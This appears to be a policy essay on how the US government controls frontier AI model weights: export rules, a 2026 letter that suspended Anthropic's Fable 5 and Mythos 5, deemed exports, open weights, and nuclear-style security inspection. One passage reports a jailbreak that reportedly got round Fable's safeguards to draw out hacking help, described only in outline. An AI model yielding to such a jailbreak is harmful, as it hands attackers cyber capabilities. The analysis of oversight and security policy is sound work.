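According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a company needed a licence to send such weights anywhere in the world if training the model had taken more than 10²⁶ calculations. Thirty thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing a realistic 400 trillion calculations a second, would take about three months to do that many. Training GPT-4 probably took about a fifth as many calculations.

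This threshold was easy to apply, because a developer knows how much computing power it has used, but it was likely to become outdated. If better methods halve the computing power needed every eight months, as they did up to 2023, a developer could match a 10²⁶ model two years later with an eighth of the calculations, and would need no licence to export the weights.

The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best published one, since a foreign customer could download something better. So whenever anyone in the world published a stronger model, the American control would have covered fewer closed ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the exemption left most open-source development outside the system. A developer would have needed a licence to send its weights to one laboratory in Brazil, but not to post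 them for everybody. In January 2025 BIS knew of no published model above the threshold, which answered the objection in practice, but only until somebody published one.

The rule extended to some weights that had never been in the United States. Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes a provision covering weights that a developer produces abroad with controlled American technology. In the rule, the Commerce Department also warned cloud companies that if they train a model for a foreign-owned customer, handing over the finished weights could count as an export.

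Companies from the United States and 18 close allies could use an exception to the licence requirement. The rule set conditions on cybersecurity and physical protection for storing controlled weights abroad, which were detailed in a supplement about data centres. BIS gave companies 120 days to comply with most of the rule, but a year to meet three paragraphs of that supplement. The security conditions were the part of the rule most likely to hinder a thief, but they didn't apply to copies kept in the United States, where the leading American companies do most of their work.

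On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the AI diffusion rule was due to bind companies, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, so nobody ever had to meet its requirements. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule and promised a replacement. When officials became alarmed about Anthropic's models a year later, the control list had no working entry for model weights.

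### A voluntary order and a compulsory letter

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that set up a voluntary framework for examining the most advanced models. Participating companies give the government confidential access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners". *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* reports that an earlier draft said 90 days. The order states that it doesn't authorise any mandatory licence for new models. Just Security points out that the order couldn't have created such a licence, since it cites no law that would allow one.

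Anthropic released Fable 5, a restricted version of Mythos 5, to the public a week later. Only selected organisations could use Mythos 5 itself. On 12 June, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners in the United States and on its own staff. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

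Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell one company, in confidence and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for something it could previously export freely. BIS had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two legal provisions the letter cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other concerns military intelligence work by a short list of countries, including China and Russia, which makes it an odd basis for cutting off civilian users in Canada.

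The letter gave no reason, but David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, gave one in public. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises his account. A trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. Sacks said the technique gave users something close to a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

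Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a much more limited jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. According to the statement, this turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find, and the government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence.

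Outsiders can't settle this, because neither side has published the demonstration. The two accounts are also partly compatible. A model has to find flaws in code before it can fix them, so the same request can serve a defender or an attacker, and a small demonstration may worry one expert much more than another. But if GPT-5.5 could do the same, restricting Fable alone would have protected very little.

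On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 came back the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. Lutnick's letters referred to "diversion risks", the usual export-control term for goods reaching the wrong user. Axios found it unclear how Anthropic had dealt with the original jailbreak.

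### Deemed exports

Export law also covers some transfers within the United States. If a company in California releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national there, the law treats the release as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. This is called a deemed export. Releases to American citizens and green card holders are exempt.

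If a French engineer on a work visa opens a file of controlled weights in San Francisco, her employer has probably exported the weights to France and needs a licence. The employer no longer needs one if she gets a green card. It is harder to say whether an export occurs if she only types questions into the model, as any customer would, and never sees the file.

Rozenshtein, who teaches law at the University of Minnesota, separates three things the government might be trying to control.

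| What the law would control | Whom it would affect | How well existing law fits |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign staff who handle the file, and anyone abroad who receives a copy | Well, because the file is the technology |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who ask for help with controlled goods, such as hacking tools | Arguably, because "technology" includes information needed to develop or use such goods |
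| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Doubtfully, because users never receive the technology |

Just Security argues for controlling answers on the grounds that a missile guidance design is equally dangerous in a leaked document and in a chat window. But Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole and didn't mention particular answers, so the government had to rely on the weakest of the three theories.

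According to Harvard Law Review, using a model probably doesn't count as a release. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology isn't enough, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that access amounts to a slow release because customers can copy a model by distillation. But the rules on deemed exports exclude finished programs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct source code from them. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members didn't think the law already covered it.

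The difference greatly affects an AI company's staff. If only the weights are controlled, the company can get licences for the few foreigners who handle the file or move them to different work. If using the model is controlled too, every foreign researcher loses access to the model the team is building and testing. Anthropic's foreign employees were in that position for two weeks in June. Rozenshtein notes that such a control could bar some of the people needed to fix the flaw that worried the government. A longer control would also make foreign researchers harder to recruit.

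The rule is a poor defence against spies because it sorts people by immigration status. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of hiding a recorder at OpenAI, held a green card, so the law on deemed exports would have treated him like an American, while a Canadian colleague on a work visa would have needed a licence.

### A licence in practice

On the day Lutnick partly relented, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI had planned a general release, but the government had asked it to wait. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved the wider launch.

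*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written by Adam Conner for the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the administration's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. The administration decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. Companies take part voluntarily, but they have all seen what happened to Anthropic.

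The timing supports Conner but doesn't prove that OpenAI acted out of fear. OpenAI may have wanted good relations with an important customer, or agreed that its model needed more testing. The motive makes little difference to a company planning its next release. If the company expects that ignoring a request will bring a letter on a Friday afternoon, it will treat the request as a requirement.

An ordinary licensing system would in some ways be easier to live with, because it has published criteria and an application form, and applicants who are refused can usually appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June decision "the worst version" of licensing, because it came after the release and was not based on an agreed test. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of the House,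 two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June what evidence he had, whether other public models had the same abilities, and who could restore access and on what criteria. They also asked whether the department had skipped a public notice that the law requires before it controls an emerging technology.

Conner and Anthropic both think the government should have some power to restrict models, so most of their dispute with the administration is about procedure. Conner writes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with disclosure and court review. Anthropic says the government should be able to block an unsafe release under a clear law.

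### Weights that anyone can download

None of these powers works well on a file that is already public. The export regulations generally don't apply to technology or software that its owner has published for anyone to use. BIS could try to narrow that exclusion for weights, but it would then face First Amendment objections. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it an open question whether weights count as speech, but would build free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless. American courts have generally required a government that licenses speech to decide promptly, allow a quick appeal and carry the burden of justifying a refusal, and Lutnick's letter offered none of these protections.

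Even a lawful control would come too late for a model that has already been published. The government could order Anthropic to switch off Fable because Anthropic controlled every copy, but nobody controls every copy of a published model.

The developer may also be outside American jurisdiction. Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. He cites a July estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. Epoch AI found a shorter gap of about three months on general tests, so holding back a closed model's hacking skills gains somewhat more time than the general figure implies, though still only months.

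The chokepoints where Khawam thinks export controls still work are probably before and after a model's weights are published, since the published file itself can't be one. Before publication, a government can examine the model and ask its developer to hold it back. Afterwards, it can restrict the chips that people need to run the model at scale or train it further. Chip controls would hinder a state far more than a criminal group with one server.

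Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* objects that the voluntary review in the 2026 framework apparently leaves out open-weight models. It opposes banning these models but sees no reason to exempt their developers from reducing risks. The omission is strange because a company can fix or withdraw a closed model after release, while a review before publication is the last chance to do anything about an open one.

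### What the controls do about theft

Export controls limit whom a law-abiding company may give a model to, but they don't stop a burglar, a bribed engineer or a foreign intelligence service from stealing the weights. Fable's weights still existed during the 19 days when nobody outside could use the model, and nothing in the published parts of Lutnick's letter required better security for them.

Wilfully exporting controlled technology without a licence can bring up to 20 years in prison, which gives prosecutors another charge against an insider who sends the weights abroad. That penalty may deter an engineer who lives in California, but it is unlikely to deter a hacker working abroad for a foreign government.

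Export controls can also improve security indirectly. A company has to know exactly who can access the weights to comply with a rule on deemed exports, and its security staff need the same information. The 2025 rule would have gone further by setting conditions for storing weights abroad. A government that wanted to prevent theft could apply similar conditions to every copy, including domestic ones, but that would be a security regulation and would need a different legal basis from an export law.

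The June directive was better suited to preventing misuse and distillation, since both depend on access to a running model. Withdrawing Fable stopped both only while the withdrawal lasted, and it also stopped legitimate work. Axios reports that allies lost tools they had been using for cyber defence. Checking users' nationality would have been less drastic than switching off the model, but Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises that companies may now need internal systems for such checks. A service with hundreds of millions of users would have to check a very large number of passports, and a determined spy could still borrow an American's account.

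### Decisions out of public view

The public learned the wording of Lutnick's letter only because Bloomberg published it four days later. The voluntary framework is even more secret. The administration reportedly finished it in early August but didn't release it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) could not determine in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing a model with foreign governments.

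*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the June order and directive are moving decisions about access into a small national-security circle, much as Leicht had predicted. Under the order, a classified threshold determines which models the government wants to see first. RUSI contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, which also lets officials demand documents and test models but sets out those powers publicly.

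Secrecy of this kind makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner imagines an administration that names its own party a "trusted partner" before an election and leaves out the other party. There is no evidence that this has happened. But the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's attempt to label it a supply-chain risk, and Rozenshtein reports that the administration had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. Without published criteria, neither Anthropic nor the government can show whether Anthropic was singled out. Courts offer limited help, because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the law that normally lets judges review agency actions. One customer, a legal technology firm, sued on 23 June, but the government withdrew the letter a week later, so the court may never rule on it.

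The government has a reasonable case for acting quickly and quietly. A new regulation takes months, and if a jailbreak does turn a public model into a hacking tool, attackers can keep using it during any consultation. Describing the technique in public would teach it to more attackers. Officials first asked Anthropic to act voluntarily, according to Sacks. They then relaxed the control within two weeks and dropped it within three. A classified threshold also has some merit, since a published one could show a rival which abilities American testers can detect.

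These reasons justify hiding the details of a flaw from the public for a few weeks. They don't explain why the letter omitted the reason, which Anthropic needed to fix anything, or why the framework was still secret in October, when nobody was claiming an emergency. The government could have published who decides, how long they have and how a company can appeal, and none of that would have revealed a vulnerability.

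Secrecy also causes problems abroad. RUSI observes that customers in allied countries lost access to a model overnight, with no explanation and no one to complain to. It expects this to strengthen the push for home-grown AI in Europe and the use of open models elsewhere. Many of those open models are Chinese, and the US government can't switch them off.

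## Inspection and security rules borrowed from nuclear and chemical plants

Lutnick's letter told Anthropic who could use its models, but not how to guard them. The United States does tell the companies that run nuclear power stations what security they must provide, and it sends inspectors to check. Until 2023 it did much the same with chemical plants. A few laws already impose milder duties of this kind on AI companies.

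### Existing duties to protect weights

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that earn more than $500 million a year and train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Such a company must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from outsiders and its own staff. If it doesn't follow the framework, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The Act sets no minimum level of protection, so a company can comply with a modest plan as long as it carries it out.

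The company has to report a theft of weights to California only if the theft leads to death or injury, so it would not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied a model and used it quietly. A publicly traded company would have to tell investors within four business days of deciding that the theft was material, unless the US attorney general allowed a delay for national security.

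No federal statute sets a minimum security standard for model weights. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compared state bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding bills failed, while those that matched companies' existing practices became law. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois lawmakers passed a frontier-model bill in 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

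The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to provide an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice that partly defines "adequate". Signatories must plan for attacks by insiders and by outsiders other than states, a standard close to SL3. They must also report a theft of weights within five days, even if it harms no one.

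The part about insiders is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own standard, which in August 2026 still did not cover sophisticated insiders. The Act also mainly concerns models on the European market, so it may not cover a model that a company keeps for its own research.

### Why a company buys too little security

Nevo argues that the market won't produce enough security because outsiders bear most of the harm from a theft, and because a company that spends heavily on security when its competitors don't loses ground to them.

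Some invented figures show how the first reason works. Suppose better security costs $2 billion and cuts the chance that someone steals a model from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. A theft would cost the company $10 billion and everyone else in the country $90 billion. On average, the better security saves the company $0.8 billion (8 per cent of $10 billion), so its shareholders would rather not pay for it. But it saves the country as a whole $8 billion (8 per cent of $100 billion), so the country would be better off if the company paid.

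The conclusion depends heavily on the $90 billion estimate of harm to outsiders. If that harm were below $15 billion and the other figures stayed the same, the security would not be worth its price to anyone. The harm might well be that low for an ordinary model if an equally capable open model soon appears, but this is much less likely for a model that is unusually good at hacking or biology.

Nevo cites companies' published plans as evidence that they underinvest. In 2025 Google DeepMind proposed only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and SL2 isn't meant to stop criminal gangs or insiders. A binding rule would deal with the second reason among American companies, since they would all have to pay, but it wouldn't slow a Chinese competitor.

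### Eight existing regimes

The United States has dealt with this problem in other industries. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025), another RAND report, compares seven American security regimes and also draws lessons from an eighth, for cloud services.

| What the regime protects | Form of the rules | How anyone checks | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power plants | Conditions of the operator's licence | Operators' reports and government inspections | Fines; loss of the licence |
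| High-risk chemical plants (until 2023) | 18 goals, with the means left to each plant | The government reviews each plant's security plan and inspects | Fines; closure |
| The electricity grid | Industry standards that the government makes binding | Audits | Fines |
| Classified information at contractors | Detailed procedures | Government reviews | Loss of contracts; prison for individuals |
| Other sensitive defence data at contractors | Cybersecurity standards written into contracts | At first the contractor's word, now often an outside assessor | Loss of contracts |
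| Cloud services for federal agencies | Standards that rise with the sensitivity of the data | Outside assessors and automated scans | Loss of authorisation |
| Health records | Fixed rules plus each provider's own risk assessment | Random audits, and investigations after complaints | Fines; prison in the worst cases |
| Payment card data | 12 requirements written by the card industry | Network scans and outside assessors | Fines; loss of the right to take cards |

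Regulators got the worst results when they let organisations assess their own security. The health department relied mainly on self-assessment in the early years of its regime. When it began auditing a sample, it found that many organisations lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. The Pentagon let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity until a 2019 audit found that some did not use multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity.

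Outside checks also failed when there were too few checkers or their tools were poor. The federal programme for cloud services approved providers so slowly that some agencies used unapproved ones. Some scanners that test payment systems missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. Officials overseeing chemical plants went more than ten years without updating their cybersecurity guidance.

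Mitch and colleagues turn these lessons into four options for AI:

- Congress creates a new institute in the Department of Commerce. Developers of high-risk models must register them and submit a security plan for approval. The institute inspects the company, government hackers test its defences, and a company that fails can face fines or a suspension of its operations.
- The government buys AI only from developers whose security an outside assessor has approved.
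- The industry sets up its own body, which certifies members and publishes the names of those that pass.
- Companies regulate themselves, while the government shares intelligence, helps to write standards, and lends them its hackers and vetting programmes.

They don't pick one of the options, because they think the choice depends on how dangerous the models are. They rate only the first as strong enough to protect against states. The voluntary options have a further weakness, because a thief can target the worst-guarded company that has a frontier model, and a careless company is the most likely to opt out.

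The comparison can't show which regime produces the best security, because organisations publish little about how well their defences work. Few of the team's 17 interviews were with current employees of AI companies. The team's findings about how checks fail are better supported than its ratings of the four options.

### The attack a nuclear plant must withstand

Much like RAND's scale, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) rules begin by defining an attacker, called the "design basis threat". The public version describes well-trained people, willing to kill and die, who attack in one or more teams with automatic weapons and explosives. They may also have an employee's help, bring a bomb in a vehicle or boat, and attack the plant's computers. The NRC gives details such as the number of attackers to plant operators but not to the public.

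A nuclear plant's operator pays for the guards and barriers and has much freedom in how to use them. It also identifies "target sets", combinations of equipment whose loss would probably damage the reactor's core. At least once every three years, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stages mock attacks on the plant over several days. Both sides carry weapons that fire laser beams, while a separate shift of guards protects the plant. If the attackers reach and "destroy" everything in a target set, they win, and the inspectors stay until the operator has put at least a temporary fix in place.

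In the 1990s, mock attacks exposed significant weaknesses at roughly half the nuclear plants tested, even though operators knew the date months ahead. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission strengthened its rules after the attacks of September 2001, and mock attackers have since won much less often.

The nuclear power industry has had too much influence over its security tests. In 2004 it hired Wackenhut, a company that guarded many of the plants, to supply the mock attackers. Wackenhut also guarded a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, where the Department of Energy's inspector general found that two members of the guard force had seen the attack plans before a drill in 2003. In 2006 Congress's auditors reported that NRC staff were drafting a description of the attack plants must be prepared to stop, and had removed some weapons from it after the industry objected. That made it look as if the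 NRC had based the requirement partly on what operators thought they could afford to stop.

### The same test for an AI company

A version for AI companies could work like this:

1. An agency defines the attack with help from the intelligence services. It might start with RAND's SL3 attacker and add the best AI models such an attacker could get.
2. The company chooses its own defences and submits a plan.
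3. The company stores a dummy file among its real weights, with the same size, encryption and access rules, so the test never puts a real model at risk.
4. Government hackers try to get a readable copy of the dummy out. The target set has three items: the encrypted file, the key that unlocks it and a route out of the building or network.
5. If they succeed, the company must close the gap or move its best models somewhere safer before the inspectors leave.

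Nevo proposes something close to the fourth step. He wants the NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, to run quarterly "live-fire" exercises against strategically important AI systems. The agencies would use unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and deception, and would sometimes start with an employee's credentials, and no commercial testing firm can lawfully imitate all of these methods.

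Stealing weights is silent and may take months, unlike an assault on a power station, which is loud and takes minutes. An exercise lasting a few days would therefore miss the slowest and most likely kind of theft. The definition of the attack would also go out of date sooner. An official who wrote it in April 2026 would have had to rewrite it by December, after the UK institute's tests of OpenAI's newest models.

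Under a 1967 regulation, nuclear operators also don't have to design their plants to withstand an attack by an enemy of the United States. The armed forces are supposed to deal with such attacks, and an enemy that bombed a reactor would have to expect retaliation. This division of labour doesn't work well for AI, because a state that copies a file may leave nothing to retaliate for. Any help the government gives a company against foreign states has to be in place before the theft.

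### Public money for shared defences

*AI Security Priorities* drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and research. They ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important step. Better sharing of information about threats and incidents came second, joint public and private investment sixth, and protocols for auditing AI companies seventh.

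Several authors stand to gain from such policies. Three work for Irregular, a firm that sells security tests and audits to AI companies and governments, and two of them founded it and own shares. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. RAND gave its peer reviewers the full disclosure and asked them to look for bias. The rankings also offer some reassurance, since Irregular doesn't sell national deterrence. But specifications for top-tier security testing, which could directly enlarge Irregular's market, came second in a separate ranking by cost-effectiveness.

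Nevo's plan for a national "sprint" would spend public money on things that no single company has enough reason to develop. The White House would coordinate the agencies for two or three years. The government would release some of its own tamper-resistant technology to chipmakers, pay for research into software that engineers can prove correct, and map the supply chain for AI hardware down to individual components. It would then build small, highly secure data centres that can run models but not train them from scratch. If a company discovered after training that its model was unusually dangerous, it could move the model into one of these centres at short notice.

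Full-sized SL5 data centres would come last. Nevo estimates they would cost tens of billions of dollars and wants the government to own them and run them with private partners, as it does its national laboratories. This stage would go beyond a middle course, because the state would own the buildings where companies do their most valuable work.

The earlier stages are easier to justify because they give the country the option of SL5 without forcing anyone to use it, and because a better chip design helps every company that buys the chip. On the economic argument, then, companies should pay to guard their own models because they profit from them, and taxpayers have reason to fund inventions that everyone can use.

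Nevo led the team that wrote RAND's 2024 scale, is a senior author of *AI Security Priorities*, and advised Mitch and colleagues on the scope of their study, so these three works are not fully independent of each other.

### Hazard levels and resident examiners

Two proposals from November 2026 would give the government more responsibility for AI security. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the security of frontier labs is "a national security responsibility, not a private business decision". They address their measures to the president, who can act faster than Congress but can't give a new regulator lasting powers.

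The other, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), is unsigned and borrows more openly from nuclear regulation. Federal agencies would have six months to publish a scale of AI hazard levels, with safeguards for each, modeled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle germs. Teams of federal examiners would then work inside the leading companies, as examiners already do at big banks and nuclear plants. They would have full access to facilities and models and check protection against both theft and misuse, but would have no say over business decisions. Companies that supply AI for high-risk military work could be liable for harm if they knowingly hid serious risks.

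Resident examiners would have the inside access that, according to Anthropic, its reviewers lacked. The hazard scale is harder to copy because a model's danger has no measure as direct as the weight of radioactive material, which officials can largely rely on to classify nuclear facilities. Computing power, the measure in the 2025 export rule, is only a rough substitute.

Three bills in Congress described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) differ on who should check AI companies. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft, would put government evaluators inside companies. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations. The July version of Trahan's bill addressed theft directly by requiring large developers to cover "model-weight cybersecurity" in a published framework and undergo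 a yearly audit (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

ARI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes starting with government examiners and adding private verifiers only once there are enough of them to resist pressure from the companies they check. Wackenhut's role in the nuclear tests supports starting with government. In September, ARI (2026) and a coalition of other groups told Senate leaders that audits must be mandatory as well as independent. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* also accepts that decisions about frontier risks shouldn't rest with "private companies acting alone".

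The White House may act first. Hashim and colleagues report that a group there called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, but a safety audit may not test a company's defences against theft.

### Box-ticking, small firms and missing expertise

A cybersecurity expert told Mitch and colleagues that organisations under detailed rules tend to complete the required steps and assume they are secure. Mock attacks are the best way to counter this, since a company can't pass one by completing paperwork. Rules that set goals and let companies choose how to meet them also help. Small medical practices struggled to assess their own risks under such rules, but OpenAI and Anthropic have the expert staff that those practices lacked.

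Strict rules could also keep small companies out of the market. The usual reply is to exempt developers below a certain size. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reports that the July version of the FRONTIER bill defined a "large" developer as one with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Few start-ups would reach that threshold. But a cheap model may also be dangerous, particularly if its developer distilled it from an expensive one, so a threshold based on spending will sometimes miss a model that needs protection.

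The shortage of expertise is a stronger objection. Commenting on a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that the framework relied on certified assessors and methods of measuring danger that don't exist yet and would take years to develop. If Congress cancelled state laws before the federal system was ready, companies might be subject to neither until it was. The SAFE AI Act wouldn't override stronger state laws, but most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months.

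At one point the health department had only 60 investigators for more than a million organisations, but the same number could put ten examiners in each of six AI companies. Hiring them would be difficult because the companies pay far more than the government. But the NSA already employs people who can break into networks, and they can test whether a dummy file gets out. This test doesn't require an agreed measure of how dangerous the real model is. Officials need such a measure only to decide which models deserve the most protection.

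### Power over the companies

An examiner who can recommend shutting down a company's computers gives the government a way to punish the company for unrelated reasons. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic had already raised that worry. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) responded to the letter by calling for a middle course. The first of the RAND team's four options would provide one. It would start with a plan to correct the fault, then impose rising fines, and reserve suspension for the worst cases.

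How well written rules protect a company depends on the people who apply them. To keep the Nuclear Regulatory Commission out of politics, Congress gave it five commissioners with fixed terms, no more than three of them from one party, but President Trump still dismissed one in June 2025. An AI regulator would face at least as much political pressure, because officials care more about what a chatbot tells voters than about how a power station is run. Limiting examiners to national security, as the unsigned framework proposes, would help if companies could challenge an order in court within days.

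Spies could also try to recruit the examiners, who would be new insiders. But the examiners can check how the company protects the weights without being able to copy them. The company could show them its logs, let them question its staff, and watch them attack the dummy file, while keeping the keys to the real weights.
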